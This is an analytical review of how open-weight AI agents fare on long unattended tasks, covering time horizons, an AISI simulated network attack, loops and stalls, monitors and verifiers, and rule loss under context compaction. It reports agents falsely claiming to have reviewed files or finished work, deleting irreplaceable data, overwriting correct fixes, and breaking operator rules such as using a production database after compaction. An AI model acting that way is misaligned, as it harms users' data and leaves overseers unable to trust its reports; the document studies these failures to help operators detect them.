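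Government testers disagree about the size of the lag too. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier across a wider range of skills. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi informally guesses that Kimi K3 is at least 4 months behind, and probably 6.

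Counting back from July 2026, and taking the longest horizon in Wikipedia's table for each date, gives these figures (all from METR's newer task set):

| Assumed lag | Comparison date | Closed model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 1 h 10 min |
| 7 months | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min |
| 8 months | November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min |
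| 10 months | September 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min |

Kimi K3's 50% horizon may be between three and a half and twelve hours, and its 80% horizon between half an hour and a little over an hour. These ranges are inferred from other models, not measured.

We can check this method against Kimi K2 Thinking, whose horizon METR measured at 58 minutes. A lag of four months would have predicted 1 hour 49 minutes, based on Grok 4, while lags of eight and ten months would have predicted 56 and 41 minutes. This favours the longer lags and the lower half of the table, but the check isn't fully independent, because METR's horizons are among the 17 benchmarks used to estimate the lag of 8 to 10 months.

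The estimate is weak mainly because closed models' horizons have been growing so fast that a six-month error in the lag changes the answer by more than a factor of three. Those horizons are also uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from under three hours to over twelve. An average lag across quizzes, mathematics and short coding problems may also not apply to long tasks. AISI found a slightly longer gap on long cyber tests than on narrow ones. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking did worse than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on agentic cybersecurity and software tasks, although Opus 4 was by then more than five months old.

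### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on a 20-hour task

There is one direct measurement of recent open models on a long task. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The attack has 32 stages. Each stage may take an agent many steps, and later stages depend on earlier ones. The agent could use up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

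On average, Kimi K3 reached stage 17 and GLM-5.2 reached stage 11, while the most capable US models, which are closed, reached stage 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole chain in one attempt out of ten. In earlier tests, the two best closed models completed it in six and seven attempts out of ten.

The compounding model from the previous section can convert these averages into per-stage success rates. If an agent has the same chance p of passing each stage, and its run ends at the first one it can't pass, it completes p(1 − p^32)/(1 − p) stages on average. An average of 11 implies a p of about 92%, 17 implies about 96%, and 28.5 implies about 99.3%. So the best closed models got stuck at a given stage about one-sixth as often as Kimi K3. These percentages are rough, because the stages surely differ in difficulty and some runs may have ended when they ran out of tokens.

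The exercise was easier than a real attack in some respects. Nobody defended the network, the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure that the exercise could be completed. An agent doing ordinary work doesn't face defenders either, but it has no guarantee that its task can be done.

Still, an open model did complete a 20-hour task of dependent steps without help. One success in ten is also reasonably consistent with a 50% horizon of a few hours.

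### Khanal and colleagues' 396 tasks

The largest study devoted to open-weight models, *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), is much more encouraging. It tested ten models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. The tasks fall into four groups by estimated human completion time: short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 minutes to 2 hours) and very long (2 hours or more). Each model tried each task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

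An example of a short software task is fixing one wrong list index, which typically takes an agent 4 to 6 steps. A long task is adding login and access tokens to a small web application, which takes 15 to 25 steps. The very long tasks include moving a program from Python 2 to Python 3 and merging five interlinked specifications into one document without contradictions.

These are the percentages of tasks that each model completed in the plain harness. The last two columns combine long and very long tasks.

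| Model | Short | Medium | Long | Very long | Software | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 93 | 93 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 94 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94 | 96 | 79 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 94 | 94 | 82 | 83 | 78 | 92 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95 | 90 | 79 | 67 | 77 | 91 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81 | 60 | 44 | 52 | 21 | 60 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 74 | 53 | 63 | 56 | 70 | 65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 44 | 37 | 55 | 12 | 54 |
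| Qwen3 30B | 76 | 48 | 22 | 34 | 12 | 41 |
| Mistral Nemo | 54 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 9 | 2 | 8 | <1 | 7 |

Mean success falls from 76% on short tasks to 52% on very long ones, but the three best models still complete about 80% of the very long tasks. Scores on short tasks are poor predictors of scores on longer ones. GLM-4.5 Air is the best of the ten models on short tasks but at least 13 points behind the top three on very long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B are level on short tasks but 20 points apart on very long ones.

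On average, how much performance falls as tasks get longer depends heavily on the kind of work. Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit for completed parts of a task. From short to very long tasks, this score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software and from 0.80 to 0.63 for web research, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for documents. But the drop in software comes largely from the weaker models. Kimi K2.5 did almost as well on long software tasks as on long document tasks, whereas Llama 3.3 70B completed 12% of the software tasks and 54% of the document ones.

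Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than simple compounding predicts, but by their method eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than predicted. The method treats a medium task as two short ones and a long task as four, which roughly matches the numbers of steps. Their example is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 76% of short tasks and so should have succeeded on 33% of long ones, but managed 22%. The only other model to do worse than predicted on long tasks was GLM-4.5 Air. On medium tasks six of the ten did worse, some only slightly. Average success doesn't fall at all from long to very long tasks. Pooling easy and hard tasks flattens the curve here, as it does in METR's data, so these results don't settle whether the hazard rises within a run.

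Another observation by Khanal and colleagues counts against a slow build-up of errors. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the agent finished even the first part of the task rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. For DeepSeek V3, it rose from 2% to 11%. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to agents persisting in early mistakes. They may be right, but the increase also means that many failures on very long tasks happened near the start, before many errors could accumulate.

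They recommend splitting long tasks into short ones, and estimate that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success on very long tasks from 80% to 93%, its rate on short tasks. The calculation behind the estimate is wrong. If a task consists of four short pieces that must all succeed, the chance of success is 0.93^4, or about 75%, lower than the 80% DeepSeek V3 gets without splitting. Splitting a task helps if something checks each piece and has the agent redo the failed ones.

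The study also reports that the variance in the four best models' outcomes is about 2.5 times as high on longer tasks as on shorter ones, and calls this a signature of capability. Most of the increase follows from lower success rates. When a model succeeds with probability p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which grows as p falls from 1 toward 0.5. DeepSeek V3's drop from 93% to 83% would by itself multiply the variance by 2.2, compared with the reported 2.5.

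### Runs that the harness cut short

The runs in this study were all short. The paper gives the step limit as 50 in one place and 70 in another, and each run had a budget of 120,000 input tokens. If that budget counts the history that the harness resends at every step, an agent whose record grows by 500 tokens a step would use it up after about 20 steps. We can't tell from this study how any of these models would behave at step 500.

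The harness also stopped a run whenever the agent made the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps. This is a sensible way to save money, but it keeps long loops out of the data. It may also have ended some good runs. An agent that runs the tests, edits a file, runs the tests, edits again and runs the tests a third time has made three identical calls in five steps. Software tasks require this cycle more than document tasks do, so the rule may account for part of the drop in software scores.

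To detect agents that had lost track of their task, Khanal and colleagues measured disorder in the last five tool calls by computing their entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of calls that went to each tool. The entropy ranges from 0 when all five calls go to one tool to 2.32 bits when each goes to a different tool. They count a "meltdown" when the entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier.

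With five calls, the closest possible entropy values to this threshold are 1.52 bits below it (two tools used twice and a third used once) and 1.92 bits above it (one tool used twice and three others used once). To count as a meltdown in the study, five calls must therefore include at least four different tools. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, writes a new version, runs the tests and reads another file meets this condition, although this is ordinary work. Reading the same file over and over never meets it, because the entropy is zero. The paper's example of disorganised behaviour (read, write, read, search, read, write) also stays below the threshold.

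This casts doubt on one of the study's more striking findings. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, two of the best models, had the highest meltdown rates on very long tasks, at 19% and 13%, while most of the weaker models had none. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models attempt ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral out of control. A more mundane explanation is that strong models use a greater variety of tools. The paper doesn't test the detector against runs that people have judged to be meltdowns, and the table meant to report the detector's accuracy is blank.

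The second harness gave agents a scratchpad for notes and inserted the notes into the instructions at every step. It didn't improve any model's partial-credit score on long and very long tasks. Kimi K2.5's score fell by 0.14 and Mistral Small 3.2's by 0.13, while the other eight models' scores fell by 0 to 0.08. The paper concludes that operators shouldn't add this kind of memory by default.

The advice is reasonable for runs of this length, a few dozen steps. Writing a note uses a step and reading the notes every time uses tokens, and the harness limited both. The full record of such a short run usually still fits in the context window, so the agent has little need for notes. In a run of several thousand steps, which the study doesn't cover, the harness has to discard most of the record, and the agent may have only its notes to rely on.

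### Why the results differ so much

METR estimates that DeepSeek-V3 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 18 minutes. Khanal and colleagues report that a model of the same name completes 80% of tasks that take two hours or more. Part of the difference may come from the version, since DeepSeek has released several updates under the V3 name. But Kimi K2.5 also completed 80% of these longer tasks, about two months after its predecessor was measured as succeeding 80% of the time on tasks of 12 to 15 minutes. Two months of improvement can't plausibly explain that difference.

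The main reason is probably that the studies define a two-hour task differently. METR mostly timed people doing its tasks, though it relied more on estimates for the longest ones. Khanal and colleagues estimated how long a person would need and checked a sample of the estimates against their own completion times. Some of their document tasks take a person 45 to 60 minutes but an agent only 4 to 8 tool calls, because most of the human time goes into reading, which a model does in seconds. When an agent needs so few steps, the human time is a poor guide to how much its errors will compound.

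Success also depends on how tightly the parts of a task are linked. In the network attack, an agent that can't pass stage 12 never reaches stage 13, whereas an agent merging five specifications can misread one and still handle the other four correctly. The web research tasks also accept approximate answers, such as a number within a range. METR has people review suspicious successes by hand, while Khanal and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty program might pass their automatic tests.

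Success rates also depend on the choice of tasks. Test designers who want to distinguish the best models look for tasks that most models fail. The top reported score on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, a set of 46 tasks, is 15.2%, or seven tasks solved. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 28%, but even 28% is far below 80%. Neither 15.2% nor 80% is the success rate of agents on long tasks in general, because no such rate exists apart from a particular set of tasks.

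The token budgets also differ. Agents had 100 million tokens per attempt at the network attack, more than 800 times the input budget in Khanal and colleagues' study. A small budget stops agents that might have succeeded eventually, but it also restricts the test to tasks that agents can finish quickly, and this second effect seems to have been larger here.

An operator should therefore count the steps a job needs, and how many of them depend on earlier ones, before considering how long a person would take. For extracting fields from a folder of reports, with a few calls per report, the document scores are the closest match, and the best open models score high. For a port in which one early decision affects everything afterwards, METR's horizons and the network attack are a closer match. On work of that kind that would take a person a few days, the best open models still fail more often than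 they succeed.

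## Stalls, loops and mistakes the agent does not notice

The log of a failed overnight run often shows how the agent stopped making progress. It may have repeated a call that wasn't working, waited for something that never came, stuck to a bad plan, given up, or reported success too early. A simple program running alongside the agent could catch some of these failures within minutes, but others leave a log that looks like ordinary work.

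### Repeated calls

*DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one with the same arguments and result, and so adds no information. In one example, an agent on the open model Qwen3-8B has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server, fails to mark the one it finds as visited, and searches again, getting the same coordinates three times.

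The *DeLoop* definition compares results as well as calls, so rerunning the tests after an edit isn't a loop if the output has changed. Khanal and colleagues' harness checked only the calls, so it could end a healthy cycle of testing and editing. But a program using the *DeLoop* definition would miss a real loop if the output included the time of day, because no two results would be identical.

Harnesses also use cruder rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends capping the number of steps, stopping when the same call appears too often within a window of recent steps, and checking whether anything has changed recently. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) counts only consecutive identical calls. It inserts a reminder after five and ends the run after eight if the calls keep failing in the same way. An agent that alternates between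 making an edit and undoing it never repeats a call consecutively, so only the window rule would catch it.

Such loops can be common. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one unnamed model made the same call three or more times in a row in 28.9% of its runs, and another did so in 12.4%. In one log, the agent wrote at turn 71 that it was giving up because the system wasn't responding, included a request for the give-up tool, and then wrote the same thing again. The harness may not have recognised the request, which would have left the agent unable to stop.

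An agent can also loop by repeating its reasoning. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models from Nvidia, describes agents that investigate exhaustively, find nothing, and reopen the question instead of accepting the negative result. Each call is of ordinary length, so the only sign in the log is the growing number of calls, which continues until the run reaches the context limit. This happened in 153 of 776 runs on a banking test before one of the later training stages and in only one run after it, so loop rates can differ greatly between two versions of the same model.

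Sometimes an agent loops because of a fault in its harness. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops with no effective limit. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects (0.7% of those scanned). The true share is probably higher, since the scan may have missed some.

### Waiting

When a command hangs, the last entry in the log is a call without a result. A time limit on every call ends the hang, but the limit has to be longer than the slowest legitimate call. If the test suite takes an hour, a frozen command can also waste an hour.

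An agent that checks a job every minute and gets the status "running" each time is harder to judge. This counts as a loop under the *DeLoop* definition, although waiting may be the right thing to do. A slow job and a dead one look the same in the agent's log, so the program would have to examine the job itself, for instance by checking whether it is still writing output.

An agent may also end its turn before it has finished the task. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examined 200 runs in which agents on two open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, had to deliver a written review. In eight runs, the first attempt produced no review. Three of these were DeepSeek runs that ended early, and the other five were Qwen runs in which the final message said that work was still under way. A user who was present could tell the agent to continue, but an unattended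 agent stays idle until the harness restarts it. A program can easily detect this failure by checking whether the expected file exists.

### Bad plans

An agent with a bad plan can produce a varied and busy log. For example, the agent porting the address program might decide to write its own text-encoding routines instead of using Go's. It could then write functions, fix compiler errors and add tests for hundreds of steps without repeating a call, so no loop detector would stop it.

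A program can catch this only if the job has some measure of progress, and many jobs have none. For the port, the measure could be the number of sample files on which both versions give the same output. If that number hasn't risen for 100 steps, the plan may be wrong, though the number can also stay flat until a large restructuring is finished.

### Giving up and stopping too soon

A program can easily detect that an agent has declared its task impossible, because the log contains a message or tool call to that effect, but it can't determine whether the agent is right. If the sample files are missing, stopping is correct, and an agent that never gives up may end up in a runaway loop like Nemotron's.

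Premature reports of success are harder to catch because the log ends the same way as in a successful run. Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026), in *Strained Coherence*, describe an agent that built a small network service, declared success and stopped. Two tests then failed because of a naming mismatch the agent had never checked.

The overclaiming study measured how often agents claim to have read material they haven't. In 124 of the 200 runs, the agent did not open all the files it was supposed to review. It admitted this in 20 runs, did not mention it in 20, and explicitly claimed to have reviewed more than it had in 84. The company hosting the model may also affect how much the agent misses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 61% of the details it was meant to find when Baidu hosted it and 42% when Novita did.

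This kind of claim is simple to check because a program can compare the list of files with the files the agent opened, but the comparison doesn't show whether the agent understood them.

Some agents finish the work but don't report it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) scores finishing and reporting separately in simulated physical tasks. Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, a small open model, reached the required state in 18.3% of episodes but received no credit because it almost never reported that it had finished.

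### Where runs first go wrong

None of this shows when the runs started to go wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 runs, of which 1,851 were on terminal tasks, 565 on software repairs and 102 on biological data analysis. The terminal and software runs came from five models, three of them open-weight (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2-Instruct), in four harnesses (mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent, OpenHands and Terminus 2). The biology runs came from eight closed models.

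Annotators counted a step as a mistake if the agent committed to something rather than just reading, the decision was wrong given the evidence available at the time, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run. Their agreement on which step it was, corrected for chance, was 0.73, where 1 is perfect. A third person settled disagreements.

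In flawed software runs, the median first mistake came at step 14 and the median run lasted 23 steps. In flawed terminal runs, the first mistake came at step 7 of 24, so most of a flawed terminal run typically comes after the agent's first mistake.

Agents still solved 72% of the software tasks on which they had made a mistake, but only 19% of the terminal tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to failing tests and error messages, which expose faults the agent's own reasoning misses. Noticing the mistake changed the agent's chance of recovery by at most two percentage points within either kind of task.

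Mistakes also came in clusters. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software work and 5.3% in terminal work. After a wrong step, the next was wrong 40.4% and 58.1% of the time, respectively. Some of this increase may come from pooling hard tasks with easy ones.

About 84% of failed software and terminal runs were silent failures, meaning that annotators had marked the last step correct. This includes the roughly 43% of failed runs in which they marked no step wrong at all, which count as silent by definition. Among failed runs with an identified mistake, the silent share works out at about 70%. A silent failure does not always involve a false claim of success, because the category also includes runs that reached their step limit while the agent was working sensibly.

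A benchmark can also score a run as solved when the agent did damage along the way. In one such run, the agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. AI judges found irreversible, destructive actions in 3 to 14 solved runs, depending on the judge. A search for suspicious commands would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions in the study.

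### A small verifier

Rahman and colleagues then asked six large models to find the first mistake in each failed run. The best identified the exact step in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs, while the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 17.9% and 27.7%. When asked only whether a software run contained a mistake, DeepSeek flagged about two-thirds of the flawed runs but also about 39% of the good ones, so an operator using it to monitor runs would get many false alarms.

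The researchers trained their own verifier, a model that judges another model's work, on 1,904 labelled runs. This verifier, Scout, has 4 billion parameters and is built on an open Qwen3 model. In the main test, Scout read several finished attempts at the same task and picked the one most likely to be correct. This raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench by 8.4 points, to 90.2%. The gains were smaller on the biology tasks (3.1 points, to 53.2%) and on SWE-bench (2.4 points, to 78.0%).

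The Terminal-Bench gain is large, but it amounts to seven or eight more of the 89 tasks solved, and most of Scout's training runs were also terminal tasks. The SWE-bench gain is smaller than it looks because it is measured from Claude Opus 4.6's single-attempt score of 75.6%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 76.8% on its own. The method also requires about five attempts per terminal task and three per software task. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier could stop an agent right after its first mistake, which would be more useful in an unattended run, but these tests used only finished runs.

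### Correct work that the agent destroys

*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16,758 software runs with the known correct fixes. The runs came from two closed GPT-5 models and five open Qwen3 models. In one harness, SWE-agent, 914 runs on SWE-bench edited most of the right functions but still produced a wrong fix. The paper classified 40% of these as coherence collapse, meaning the agent reached the right code and then overwrote it or kept changing it without settling on anything.

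In 266 of the 914 runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits remained at the end. This was more common in longer runs, though partly because short runs leave less room for three edits. In another 97 runs, the agent wrote something close to the correct fix and later spoiled it. That was no more common in long runs than in short ones.

In five runs, the agent wrote exactly the reference fix and then destroyed it, like the agent that ruined a finished port overnight. All five fixes passed the tests when Kim and colleagues resubmitted them. A harness that saves every version that passes the tests could have kept them, if the tests available during the run were good enough. But these five runs are a tiny share of the failures, and the researchers found them by comparing the code with the reference fix, which an operator wouldn't have.

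### Whether the failure types carry over to open models

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports on HORIZON, a study of over 3,100 runs, all on closed GPT-5 and Claude models. The researchers took tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots and made them longer by adding subtasks. As tasks grew longer, success held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply, earlier for websites than for databases and operating systems.

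They sorted the failures into seven types, with these examples:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails for lack of permission, and the agent continues as if it had worked |
| Instruction | The agent changes permissions on every file, including those it was told to leave alone |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before the data transfer is complete |
| Accumulated errors | An early table omits a filter, and every later analysis reuses the table |
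| False assumption | The agent assumes that every table has a column for the creation date |
| Forgetting | The agent ignores an early constraint that is still in its context |
| Memory limitation | Earlier observations have dropped out of the context |

The first four of the seven types made up 72.5% of the failures. An AI judge sorted the failures, and the researchers compared its classifications with a person's on only 40 runs.

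HORIZON can't show whether open models fail in the same ways as closed ones, but Kim and colleagues ran both kinds in the same harness. The agent edited the right functions but wrote the wrong code in 68% of failures with GPT-5, 67% with the open Qwen3-Coder-480B and 65% with Qwen3-235B. The small Qwen3-8B failed differently, with 41% of its failures coming from not opening enough of the right files. Large open models therefore seem to fail much as closed ones do on software repairs, although they fail more often.

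The evidence on planning points the same way. Planning and strategy faults made up 24% of all mistakes by the models Rahman and colleagues studied, most of which were open. Memory faults made up only 1.2%, whereas Wang and colleagues found them to be a major problem on long tasks. Rahman and colleagues' runs averaged about 30 steps, so they may have been too short for agents to forget much. The two studies also define fault types differently.

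### Whether failure can be seen coming

Pandya and colleagues looked in the agent's written reasoning for a warning sign they call strained coherence, in which the agent states that something is wrong and then proceeds without resolving it. In one task, the agent had to reconstruct a causal network in which one variable, U, had no causes. Its analysis produced two arrows pointing into U. The agent noted the contradiction, then reversed the arrows without asking why the analysis had produced them.

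The researchers used a closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check 44 runs by the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for this pattern. Of the 16 flagged runs, 15 failed, compared with 13 of the other 28. With a second open model, Gemma4-31B, 75% of flagged runs and 55% of the others failed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A program that counts words such as "however", "wait" and "contradicts" did almost as well. Of the 16 Qwen runs with the most such words, 14 failed. Counting words takes almost no compute, but it also flags agents that merely write a lot. Neither method works on models that don't write out their reasoning.

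Both alarms may come too late to save the run. The median first flag came 84% of the way through for Qwen, with nine steps left, and 83% of the way through for Gemma, with five steps left. In Rahman and colleagues' flawed terminal runs, the first mistake typically came less than a third of the way through. The two studies used different models, but strained coherence looks more like a sign that a run is already in trouble than an early warning. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers a derailment.

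### Comparisons between current open models

No published test seems to report both loop rates and early-stop rates for the leading open models. The closest is *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of conflicts between agents that operate computers. It counts the steps an agent takes after the last action the task required. The last column below shows that count divided by the mean number of steps.

| Model | Weights | Mean steps | Steps after the last required action | Share of steps |
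|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 13.4 | 1.6 | 12% |
| Kimi K3 | open | 15.4 | 2.8 | 18% |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 14.9 | 3.3 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | open | 17.8 | 4.9 | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 26.1 | 2.3 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 11.1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | closed | 19.7 | 6.6 | 34% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro stops about as promptly as the best closed models, while the smaller V4 Flash takes three times as many extra steps. The measure counts every extra step as waste, so an agent that checks its result before finishing scores worse than one that doesn't.

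The same data suggest that simple alarms would miss most failures on such short tasks. Tool errors occurred in at most 1.2% of the four open models' steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro's median failed run lasted 13 steps and its median successful run 12, so neither error messages nor run length would help an operator much to spot failures. Run length is more useful with V4 Flash, whose median failed run lasted 20 steps and median successful run 15.

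## How an agent loses its goal and its facts

A run of 13 or 20 steps fits easily into a context window, but an overnight run may not. If each step adds 500 tokens to the record, a window of 128,000 tokens is full after about 250 steps, and the harness then has to leave something out.

The crudest way to shorten the context is truncation, in which the harness drops the oldest text. This requires no model call, but the oldest text usually includes the instruction, so some harnesses keep the first and latest messages and drop the middle. Compaction instead replaces the removed text with a model-written summary.

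The agent can also keep notes in files. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "workspace" for the files, terminals and logs that persist between an agent's sessions. Notes on disk survive any number of compactions, but they help only if the agent writes down the right things and rereads them. With retrieval, the harness stores old records and brings back those that resemble the current step. But a search for "merge duplicate records" may well miss a sentence about which database to leave alone.

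### One rule through two compactions

Suppose an operator asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records and adds, "Work on the copy. Do not touch the production database." A configuration file lists the connections to both databases.

At step 250 the harness compacts the agent's history into a summary. The summary lists the script the agent has written, the matching rules it settled on, two bugs it fixed and the 4,100 records it has merged. It ends with "currently working on the copy", which is accurate but reduces a prohibition to a description of what the agent is doing now.

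At step 500 the harness compacts the context again. The model summarises the first summary together with 250 newer steps, and "currently working on the copy" looks like a passing detail. The second summary mentions 4,900 remaining records, a tested script and the configuration file, but leaves out that the agent is working on a copy.

At step 530 the server with the copy stops responding. The agent opens the configuration file, finds another connection with the same tables, checks that it works, and runs the script there. This is a sensible way to handle a dead server, given the text in the agent's context. The script is correct and the agent's morning report is honest, so the agent would pass a test of its skill at step 530.

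During compaction, the harness prompts the model for a summary that lets the work continue, so the model may leave out a prohibition that hasn't mattered yet. Later summaries can't restore the rule, because the model writes each one from the previous one. If each compaction had an 80% chance of keeping the rule, the rule would survive four compactions 41% of the time.

### How often compaction erases rules

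In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026; not the Chen who is first author of *The Horizon Gap*) measured this kind of loss. Each test episode begins with a rule, continues with a long stretch of harmless work, and ends with a request that would break the rule. Five of the nine rules are company policies, such as sending no email outside the company or buying nothing over $100. The other four are general safety norms, such as not deleting production data. A program checks whether the agent's final tool call broke the rule.

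These are the percentages of episodes in which each model did the forbidden thing, with 27 episodes per figure:

| Model | Weights | No rule given | Rule in full view | Rule, then one compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | open | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| GLM-5.1 | open | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | closed | 56 | 0 | 41 |
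| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | closed | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| All seven | | 47 | 0 | 30 |

On average, a single compaction removed about two-thirds of the rule's effect. In a separate test with repeated compactions, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds. An agent that fills its context window every 250 steps would reach the fourth round at about step 1,000.

Chen also argues that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek broke the rules in 16 of 27 episodes after compaction and in 10 of 27 when it had never seen them. Chance could explain that difference.

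There is better evidence that agents break a rule because compaction removes it. Agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 episodes where the compacted text had lost it, and in none of the 90 where the text still contained it. These counts include episodes in which Chen had planted text meant to push the rule out. In another test, GLM-5.1 broke the rules 60% of the time when it worked from a summary without the rule, but never did after Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

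The model that writes the summary matters more than the model that acts on it. Chen had three models write summaries for one another. Agents working from GLM's summaries broke the rules in 7–13% of episodes, whichever model was acting, while those working from DeepSeek's did so in 33–93%. The summarising tool's instructions or settings probably matter too, because even GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 70% of 20 episodes when Chen used LangMem, a ready-made tool.

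As Chen lowered the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Truncation that kept only recent text led to violations in 38% of episodes, but a method that always kept the oldest turn led to none.

Compaction raised violations of the five company policies by 33 to 67 percentage points and violations of the four safety norms by 0 to 14. The ban on deleting production data had the largest increase among the norms, at 14 points. Models often refuse to delete production data even without being told, so losing the written rule does less harm. But the agent with the customer records runs an ordinary script on the wrong database rather than deleting anything. That is closer to breaking Chen's rule about using only one approved server region, and violations of that rule rose 33 points.

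An operator can't use these rates to predict how often an overnight agent will break a rule. In every test episode someone asks for the forbidden action, whereas an unattended agent has to come across it in the course of its work, though it has many more steps in which to do so.

This failure, at least, has a simple remedy. Violations didn't rise when the rule was in the system message, the standing instruction that many harnesses exclude from compaction. Chen also tested pinning, in which the harness puts the exact wording of the rule back after every compaction. Pinning took about 47 tokens and cut violations to 0% for all seven models, while agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Operators who run open-weight models can add this to the harness themselves. But pinning works only for rules that someone has put into words, so it may miss something an agent has worked out over 100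 steps, such as the fact that the old program tolerates empty postcodes.

### Rules that fade while still in view

An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had 12 models investigate a simulated server fault. At the second turn, each model read a file of formatting rules, with three requirements and five prohibitions. Some turns later, it had to write a report on the incident.

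The open model Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials when the report came at turn 5, but in only 20% when it came at turn 25. Qwen 3.5, also open, fell from 60% to 10%. Both models still included a required incident number every time, so an operator who checks only for required items would miss these violations.

Gamage concludes that prohibitions fade and requirements persist, but the data for individual rules only partly support this. Most of the decline comes from the ban on bullet points, which are a natural way to write an incident report. In the four models with such data, the other prohibitions still held in at least 87% of trials at turn 25, except that Mistral obeyed the ban on code blocks in only 53%. Qwen left out one of the three required items, a closing tag, more than half the time at every conversation length. The open model Gemma 4 31B obeyed nearly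 every rule throughout.

The cause of the decline isn't settled either. Gamage attributes it to the growing amount of text between the rule and the reply, but acknowledges that a model that used bullet points at turn 10 still has them in its context at turn 16 and may be continuing the pattern, much as the models in Sinha and colleagues' study did with their own wrong sums.

### Goals under pressure

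Goal drift is harder to test because it requires a measure of how far an agent has moved from its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated share portfolio. The system message told them to pursue one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies they held. News stories and client emails then pushed them toward another goal, such as profit, but never directly ordered them to pursue it. Every share served one goal or the other, so each purchase showed which goal the agent was following.

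The researchers calculated the share of the budget that each agent invested in line with its goal, φ, once without pressure and once with it. The drift score is

GD = φ(without pressure) − φ(with pressure),

or zero if the difference is negative. An agent that puts 80% of its budget into the right shares when left alone, and 60% under pressure, scores 0.2.

All four models were closed and are now old. When the system message only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents meant to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those meant to minimise emissions. Adding two emphatic sentences that told the agent to ignore the other goal greatly reduced the drift.

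In a harder version, the agent was instructed to pursue the second goal temporarily and then return to the first. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps on the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents drifted more by keeping shares they should have sold than by buying the wrong ones.

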